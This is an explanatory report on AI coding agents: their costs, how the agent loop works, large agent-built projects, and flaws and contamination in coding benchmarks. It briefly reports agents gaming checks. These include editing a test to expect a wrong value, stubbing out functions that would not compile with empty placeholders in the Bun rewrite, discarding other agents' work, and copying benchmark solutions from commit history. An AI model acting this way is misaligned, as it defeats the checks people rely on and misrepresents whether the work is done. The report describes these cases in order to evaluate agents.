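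Companies usually plot such results with computation on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the amount used. The line looks like steady progress although computation is growing exponentially. Ord points out in his Forethought essay that repeating attempts often produces a line of the same shape, so the chart for o1 can't show how much better one long attempt is than many repeated ones.

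Frontier models can be very expensive to run. Ord's essay put the cost of an early version of o3 at about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that an untrained person would solve for $3 each. In April 2025, Ord (2025) reported that the estimate for a cheaper setting of o3 had risen from $20 to $200 per task, and presumed that the $3,000 figure had risen to $30,000.

Ordinary use is much cheaper. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #188* (2026), OpenAI pitched GPT-6.1 Sol as close to GPT-6 Astra in quality at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At that price, an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning costs 50 cents, a vote over 64 such answers costs $32, and 1,000 attempts cost $500.

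By Naam's account, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on a mathematics problem. A run like that is far more expensive. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second throughout, the output alone would cost about $1.6 million at Sol's price. This is a rough guess, because the model was unreleased and agents also spend time reading and waiting.

### Does the cost limit progress?

Ord thinks it may. In the chart for o1, using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. That is half the slope for computation at answer time, so developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in computation at answer time.

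Such increases were practical while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. Once it uses as much computation as pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, where one unit is the computation used for pre-training. Ord judged in October 2025 that the leading companies were probably close to this point. Developers would then mainly have to increase computation at answer time, which costs money each time the model is used.

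Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) estimates what AI models cost per hour of human work, using a METR chart of how long a task each model can complete half the time at a given cost. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. o3 cost about $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 on the longest tasks it could complete, compared with $120 for a human engineer. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones. Models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. However, Ord had only a few models to compare and warned that the prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

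Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including the point that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful. But it argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

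Epoch also doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI left the numbers off the computation axis, the chart has few points for measuring a slope, and better training methods can change the slope. In one experiment, at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO.

Epoch acknowledges that its estimate of falling costs also has weaknesses. Part of the fall comes from small distilled models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use and probably can't work well as general agents below a certain size.

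Ord and Epoch mostly measure different prices. Ord's figures are for the best models when they were new, while Epoch's trend tracks the price of a fixed level of ability over time. Both can be right. If so, high costs would delay the use of a new ability more than prevent it. If a task at first costs 100 times what its user is willing to pay, it would become affordable in two to three years at Epoch's rate.

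## How a coding agent works in a real codebase

The two main coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An engineer starts one in a project's folder and types a request in ordinary English. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains what happens next in Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. After each tool call, the harness adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call.

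### One bug fix, from report to pull request

Suppose a customer reports that an invoice for three items at $2.49 each, with 15% off, comes to $6.36 when it should be $6.35. An engineer pastes the report into the agent and asks for a fix.

By then the prompt contains general instructions, tool definitions, a note on which files and networks the agent may use, any project-specific instructions, and the name of the current folder. The report goes at the end, and the model responds with its first tool call. A vague report can already lead to a bad fix at this stage. This one doesn't specify whether to round each price or only the total, and if the model picks the wrong one, it may write a tidy fix for the wrong problem.

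Next the model calls a text search tool, perhaps to find the word "discount". The matching lines enter its context, and it makes further tool calls to open the files that look relevant. An overly broad search can fill the context with hundreds of useless lines. The model may also find an old copy of the function that the program no longer uses.

To reproduce the fault, the model writes a short script that creates the customer's invoice and prints the total. The harness runs the script and adds the wrong total, 6.36, to the context. The model can run the same script after each change to see whether the fault is gone. But the script might crash for an unrelated reason, such as a missing database, and the model may then work on that problem instead.

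The code in these files rounds each discounted price from $2.1165 to $2.12 before adding the three. The model outputs an edit that rounds only the total, and the harness applies it to the file and returns the changed lines. Edits often failed in early agents. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent of the same name with GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and 51.7% of the agent's runs included at least one failed edit. The agent had a 90.5% chance of eventually making an edit successfully, but that chance fell to 57.2% once the first try had failed.

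The script now prints 6.35, so the model runs the project's tests. One fails because the printed invoice shows $2.1165 beside each item and the test expects $2.12. The test's name and both values are added to the model's context. The model revises the code to use exact prices in the sum and rounded ones on the invoice, and all the tests pass. A model may instead change the test to expect the wrong value, which is a form of reward hacking. It may also keep making changes without getting closer to a fix. SWE-agent's successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while its unsuccessful ones averaged 21.

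Finally, the model runs commands to save the change and open a pull request, which lets other people review the change before it joins the codebase. A fix can pass every test and still be too narrow. If a separate file for calculating refunds has the same mistake and no test covers refunds, the loop won't reveal it. Yang and colleagues had a language model sort 248 of SWE-agent's failures by cause, and in about half, the agent's code was wrong or too specific to the example in the report.

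The harness resends the whole conversation at every step, so the amount of text the model reads grows quickly. If the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds s more, then over n calls the model reads

n × P + s × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more per step, 50 calls come to 2.95 million tokens, although the last prompt has only 108,000. Companies avoid most of this cost with prompt caching, which reuses the computation for any opening stretch of the prompt that hasn't changed. Even a small change near the top makes the rest of the cache useless. Bolin reports that Codex once listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, and the cache missed as a result. Codex now adds a new message when a setting changes, where possible, and leaves the earlier text alone.

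### Tools designed for a model

SWE-agent showed how much the harness matters when the model stays the same. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 bugs from SWE-bench in three settings. The model solved 2.7% when software picked out the relevant-looking files and it had to write a fix straight away. It solved 11.0% when it could work in a loop with an ordinary Linux command line, and 18.0% when it had SWE-agent's own commands for searching, viewing and editing files.

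They then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time.

| Version of SWE-agent | Bugs solved |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 18.0% |
| Shows 30 lines of a file at a time instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| Shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Has no special search commands | 15.7% |
| Shows search results one by one | 12.0% |
| Has no special edit command | 10.3% |
| Accepts edits without checking their syntax | 15.0% |
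| Keeps all earlier command output in the context | 15.0% |

With 300 bugs, three percentage points is nine bugs, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. The comparison of search tools is still informative. When the model stepped through matches one at a time, as people are used to doing, it tended to look at every match until it ran out of money or context, and it did better with no search commands. The standard search tool lists up to 50 matches at once. If there are more, it shows none and prompts the model to narrow its search.

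*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that interfaces like SWE-agent's are a stopgap, and that developers should redesign software so agents can use it directly. The main products use a simpler approach. Bolin lists an ordinary command line, web search and a tool for updating a plan among Codex's tools, and users can connect others. This suggests that newer models need less protection from the command line than GPT-4 Turbo did.

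### Long jobs in a limited context

A long job can fill the context window, so both products use compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with something shorter. Codex users first had to request a summary. Codex now compacts automatically once the conversation passes a set length, and the shortened version includes an encrypted item that carries over some of the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. Claude Code writes a summary that keeps the user's requests and important pieces of code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. In the billing example, an agent told at the start not to touch the tax module might edit it three hours later.

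Rules of this kind therefore belong in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, and Codex uses AGENTS.md, which Claude Code can also read. Such a file might explain how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. Anthropic recommends adding a rule when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. Longer files take up more context in every session, and Codex limits its combined instructions to 32 KiB by default, according to Vaughan's *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code Level* (2026). An agent may still break a rule in the file. Anthropic says that Claude treats these files as context and follows short, specific instructions more consistently. For a rule that must always hold, an engineer can set permissions or have the harness run a check after each edit.

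Sub-agents also save space in the main agent's context window. The main agent can, for example, ask one to find every place where the program rounds a price. The sub-agent may read 40 files in its own context window, but it returns only a summary. If that summary leaves out the refund code, the main agent may never find it.

For larger jobs, Claude Code has dynamic workflows. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes these as scripts that Claude writes for a particular task and that run many sub-agents at once. The script, an ordinary program, controls when each agent runs, so no single model has to keep track of the whole job in its context.

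An agent can't work unattended if it needs approval for every command. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks those that look risky. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*, a user can also set a completion condition, and Claude works until it meets the condition, a model classifies the condition as impossible, or an error comes up that the user has to fix. Claude Code can undo its edits to files, but not its changes to a remote database. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox that limits what they can access, but the sandbox doesn't cover external tools the user connects.

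### A C compiler written by 16 agents

A compiler translates a program people can read into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write one for the language C in early 2026. Without internet access, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, for just under $20,000.

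The harness was simple. It ran each agent in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one finished. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by shutting down the program running it. No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file naming it to the shared code, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced one to choose another. New sessions started with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep notes on their progress for later sessions.

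Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected existing test suites for compilers and wrote scripts that tried to compile well-known programs. He kept the test output to a few lines so that it wouldn't fill the context. Because agents would spend hours running tests, he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, which made it easy to see whether it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests.

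This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got around this by using GCC, a widely used C compiler that he trusted to be correct. A new script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel then failed, the fault was among the selected files, and the script could switch some of them back to GCC to narrow it down. This let each agent work on a different bug. Some files failed only in combination with another, so the agents also had to search for pairs.

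The finished compiler can build a version of Linux that starts up on three families of processor. It also compiles large programs such as the databases PostgreSQL and SQLite, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it isn't a drop-in replacement for a real compiler. The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. On ordinary PC processors, it has to call GCC for a small piece of 16-bit code that Linux needs to start, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a runnable program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.

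Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that already worked, despite the automatic checks he had added to prevent this. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do. He judged the code reasonable but far below what an expert would write. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, also reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI.

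### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which makes programmers manage memory by hand. Bun had many bugs in which it used memory after releasing it, released it twice or never released it. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that causes the first two kinds, and Rust programs release most memory automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Claude was his employer's product.

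He first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust. A workflow then determined how long each piece of data should stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second file. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows over the 11 days, with up to 64 agents at a time. In most of them, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changed code but none of the first agent's reasoning. In one case, they noticed that new code which compiled and looked plausible would release memory that another part of Bun was still using.

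When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the workflow and left the code to the agents. Two minutes into the main run, agents sharing a folder began using version-control commands that hid or discarded one another's work, so he banned those commands. When he later asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

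None of the code worked when the agents first finished translating it. After they had sorted out how its parts depended on one another, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the agents to fix. The next step was to pass Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks. The tests were in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they could run on the new version without translation. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked himself that the tests were running.

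The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. About 92% of the input was cached text, which is much cheaper to process. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year. Even if his estimate is too high, people would almost certainly have taken far longer than 11 days.

By July, users and developers had found 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a value and added a file to a list. The Zig version ran the line every time, but the Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler leaves out of the finished program, so the file was never added. In another, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million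 to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig release. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. About 4% of the Rust code is still in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler can't guarantee that memory is handled correctly. This is partly because Bun relies on C and C++ libraries. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. Willison confirmed this on his own copy in July, when Bun's other users could still get the Rust version only as a test release.

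Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, was less impressed. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he recalls that Sumner used to rush into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results. Sumner doesn't blame Zig for the bugs either, and says that other projects in the language don't have them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from revisiting old code with better tools rather than from Rust.

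### What the tests provided

Carlini and Sumner both started with a nearly complete description of what the software should do, in a form that a computer could run. Carlini had test suites and GCC, and Sumner had Bun's tests and the old program. An agent unsure of the right behaviour could usually find out without asking anyone. This made it possible to split the work among dozens of agents and to reject bad code automatically.

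Most software work has no such description. For a new billing feature, someone has to decide whether to round each price or the total, and how to handle refunds. An agent can write its own tests, but if it has misunderstood the request, the tests will probably contain the same mistake. Carlini warns that the checks must be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. The operating system that Fable 5.2 built from an empty folder is only a partial exception, since a computer can easily check whether it starts up.

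Even in these two projects, the tests didn't cover everything. All of Bun's tests passed while some of the 19 faults were still in the code, and no test suite measures whether a compiler will be easy to maintain. But better tests wouldn't have solved every problem. The speed of compiled programs is easy to measure, and Carlini had assigned an agent to improve it, but the programs still ran slower than those compiled by GCC.

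Good tests also take a long time to write. Sumner started Bun in 2021, so its developers had years to build up the tests the agents relied on. The 11 days and $165,000 don't include that work.

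## How coding ability is measured, and why the tests wear out

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, also relies on tests that programmers wrote for their own projects. Its tasks are bugs and feature requests that people have already resolved, so a computer can grade a new solution with the tests written for the original one. Reusing past work makes it easy to produce hundreds of realistic tasks, but it also caused most of the problems that led OpenAI to abandon two versions of the benchmark in 2026.

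### How a SWE-bench task works

Each task starts with a GitHub issue, a public report of a bug or missing feature. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects. In each case, the project later accepted a pull request that resolved the issue. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the human solution or the tests.

When the model has finished, software applies its changes and runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the human fix, so if one fails, the model has broken something that used to work. The model has to pass every test in both sets.

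One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function overlooks x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, it doesn't return 0 for a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, although 289 is 17 × 17. The model has to find the function and add the missing case.

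When SWE-bench came out in October 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Some tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests failed for unrelated reasons, such as the version of Python on the machine. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this set in August, when GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, but it had risen only six points in the previous six months.

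### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and a further team rechecked any problem they found. The tests or the description had serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

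The most common flaw, found in 49 tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, the human fix included a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. A model that solves the problem but gives its function a different name will fail before the tests check what its code does.

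In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. In the SymPy task, for example, the original pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the model gets the description of only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

If the 82 flawed tasks can be passed only by knowing their hidden requirements, a model without that knowledge can score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score was already close to this. As models solve more of the sound tasks, the flawed ones make up a larger share of those left unsolved, and the last few points become a worse measure of skill.

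Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. The 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI found make up 16% of the full set, even though it audited only about a quarter of the tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Models that have seen the answers

Contamination inflates scores, and SWE-bench is exposed to it because its issues and fixes are all public. OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks they had considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

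OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for 15 turns, trying different prompts to bring out anything they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the issue and the exact change that fixed it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from another project's code. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short piece of the description. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest examples for leaks.

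These examples show that all three models had memorised some tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI reports evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but doesn't say by how much. It stopped publishing its own results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. The company promised harder and more varied tasks, with code that models had not yet seen (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026.

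OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents based on Codex examined each one by running the tests and studying earlier attempts, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That category is narrower than OpenAI's, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

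A task is too easy to pass when its tests cover only part of what the description asks for, as with the billing tests that missed refunds. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. It means a model passed 587 of the 731. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. By the agents' count, only about 30 tasks had tests that covered too little, so weak tests can't explain all 56. The model must also have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or remembering the original solution.

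Some models found the solution during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro. It had found models copying solutions from the project's commit history, the record of changes stored with the code.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed

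OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified began with tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict but could easily miss ones that were too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) started with patches (sets of code changes) that had passed the tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Two of them worked on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest.

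The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers accepted or rejected each patch as they would in their normal work, and gave their reasons.

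The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had accepted all of them. Maintainers evidently differ in taste, and a project's standards can change. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. Without the adjustment, the maintainers accepted about a third to a half of these patches.

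Some patches were rejected for quality, such as poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. Others had more serious problems: they fixed the issue but broke other code, or didn't fix the issue at all. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that were rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

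METR asked the maintainers not to mind if a patch came without its own tests, which favored the models. But each model had only one try, which put it at a disadvantage, since a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was more than a year old by late 2026, so the share of rejections may well be lower now.

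The 31 patches that had failed the tests in METR's study covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers thought the tests had rejected a good patch in only one of those tasks. This low count can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, which counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, whether or not they had done so. A patch can fail an unfair test and still be bad. METR's figure is also very uncertain because it comes from only 27 tasks.

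### FrontierCode

Several newer benchmarks try to avoid these problems. One is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes Devin, and its grading is meant to predict whether a maintainer would merge the code. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed grading criteria for every task. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the number and importance of the criteria it meets.

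Some of the grading methods address the flaws in SWE-bench. If an agent gives a function an unexpected name, a language model adjusts the tests to match, so the Pylint problem shouldn't arise. If an agent writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the original code, where they should fail if they detect the bug.

One task is to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the same place. The program's output is correct, so the solution would pass an ordinary test. It fails the task because if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of a long warning would go there.

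Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest when FrontierCode came out in June 2026, averaging 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition, which also sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't inspect them to check its claim that FrontierCode wrongly accepts far fewer solutions than SWE-bench Pro. Language models judge the style of the code, so the grading may also contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

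### Terminal-Bench

In Terminal-Bench, an agent works at a command line on jobs such as repairing a database, training a model or writing a proof in Lean, and tests check the results. Researchers at Stanford and the Laude Institute, a non-profit, run it with outside contributors and treat it as software that needs regular repairs. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that one task's instructions asked for a query in PostgreSQL while its tests were written for Spark SQL, a different version of SQL. Version 2.1 fixed the mismatch.

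By mid-2026 the best agents were passing more than 80% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, so its developers released version 3.0 with 74 harder tasks. Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, scored 83.8% on the old version and 33.8% on the new one. The harder tasks also separated models better. Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7.

For version 4.0, the team removed eight tasks, including two that the latest models always solved and two whose solutions had become public. They also fixed 19 others and gave agents eight hours for every task, because time limits had been cutting off some attempts. Under the new numbering scheme, everyone has to run their models again when the first number changes, but a change in the second number only requires regrading the old answers.

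Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first on 28 November 2026 with 67.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra was third with 64.1%, a difference of about two of the 66 tasks. Four days earlier, AnotherWrapper's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, which collects published results, had ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 70.6%. The best score on version 3.0 was 34.4%, but the higher scores on version 4.0 don't show that agents became twice as good in a few months, because the tasks and time limits changed along with the models.

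### MirrorCode

MirrorCode tests agents on much larger jobs. Epoch AI and METR launched it in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The agent has to write a new version of an existing program without seeing the original code, though it can read the documentation and run the program any number of times. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of the tests are hidden, so the agent can't pass by storing the right answers. The tests compare only outputs, so the agent can organise its code and name its functions in any way.

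Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure under the benchmark's rules. In another case, an agent worked on one program for 19 days at a cost of $2,600.

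Contamination is possible here too, because the original programs are open source. Epoch tested whether the models remembered them. Agents succeeded on several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did, so memorisation is probably not the main explanation for the results, though Epoch doesn't rule out that it helped. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, and that no model could complete the most complex programs.

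### The same model in different harnesses

A score also depends on the harness, as the SWE-agent experiments showed. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists both Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro results, which use one harness for every model, and the results developers publish themselves. The two lists have different leaders with very different scores.

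| Benchmark | Best score | Harness | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, tested by Scale AI | 61.5% (Muse Spark 1.1) | The same for every model | September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro, developers' own figures | 89.9% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Each developer's choice | October 2026 |
| FrontierCode, hardest 50 tasks | 13.4% (Claude Opus 4.8) | Not named | June 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, tested by Artificial Analysis | 67.2% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Not named | November 2026 |
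| MirrorCode | 56% (Claude Opus 4.7) | Epoch AI's simple loop with a command line and file editor | June 2026 |

### What a score says about real work

Benchmark scores are most useful for comparing models on the same version of a test with the same harness. Even then, a gap of two or three points may be chance. Large changes over time are more convincing. Flawed tests can't explain the rise on SWE-bench from 2% to about 80%, because the flaws were there from the start and mostly lowered scores. Contamination may explain part of it. But METR's maintainers, who judged patches without using the tests, also accepted many more from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so at least some of the improvement was real.

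A benchmark score is a poor estimate of how much work an agent can finish. If a model from 2025 scored 60% on SWE-bench Verified, METR's adjusted results suggest that maintainers would accept its first attempt on about 30% of similar issues. Those issues are also small, and they come from well-tested public projects. The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model could build a large new feature in a company's private code.

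MirrorCode is better evidence that agents can write large programs, but only when an existing program fully defines what the new one should do. Carlini's compiler and Sumner's version of Bun had the same advantage. None of these benchmarks measures whether an agent can find out what a customer needs, or whether its code will still be easy to change in two years.

A company can get a more relevant result by testing an agent on old issues from its own private code. The model is unlikely to have seen those issues, and the engineers who know the code can review the agent's work. This is slower than looking up a score, and the company would have to repeat the test as models change.

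## How engineers came to rely on AI code, and how they check it

The first AI tools to spread among professional programmers worked as autocomplete. GitHub Copilot, the best known, suggested the next few lines as an engineer typed, and the engineer immediately accepted or rejected them. With a coding agent, an engineer instead describes a task, leaves the agent to work and gets back a finished change. The change may run to hundreds of lines across ten files, and someone has to decide whether to accept it when no person has read the code.

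In mid-2025, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues) reported a controlled study of people who regularly used copilots. Delegating work to agents reduced the effort of finishing a task, and the agents completed some tasks that the participants might not have managed alone. The researchers were less sure that users understood what the agents were doing.

### The change in late 2025

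Many engineers say the real shift to AI-written code came in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In *November Inflection*, a note on his website, Martin Fowler (2026) quotes Adam Tornhill, who had been programming for almost four decades. Tornhill wrote his last lines of code by hand sometime in late 2025 and has since shipped plenty of code that agents wrote under his direction. Fowler also quotes Simon Willison, who thought the models had improved only incrementally, but enough to handle many harder coding problems.

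In LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026), Willison said he was most impressed that the new models could call tools for hours without getting worse. He said they still made things up, but it was now trivial to have them fix their own errors. Peter Steinberger, who created the document software PSPDFKit, said that in May 2025 he was amazed when some prompts produced code that worked straight away, and that by the end of the year he expected it.

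The date is approximate, since Fowler and Willison both also credit GPT-5.2, which came out in December. Fowler adds that the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told LeadDev that people had learned to use the models better and had better tools around them. So some of the change engineers noticed that winter may have come from their own practice.

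These accounts also come from enthusiasts, several of whom write about AI for a large audience. Some sceptics did change their minds. Willison links to a long account by Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic about coding agents, who started with a simple program to collect information about YouTube videos and worked up to a new version of scikit-learn. Others haven't been persuaded. Fong-Jones's wife, also a programmer, asked her why she would take away the fun part. Andrew Kelley, who criticised the Bun rewrite, bars contributions written with language models from Zig, the programming language he created.

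None of these accounts includes a controlled experiment comparing the models from before and after November. Adoption rose quickly afterwards, which is consistent with the models having improved, but engineers also adopt tools because their colleagues are excited about them or their employers require them.

### How much engineers use agents

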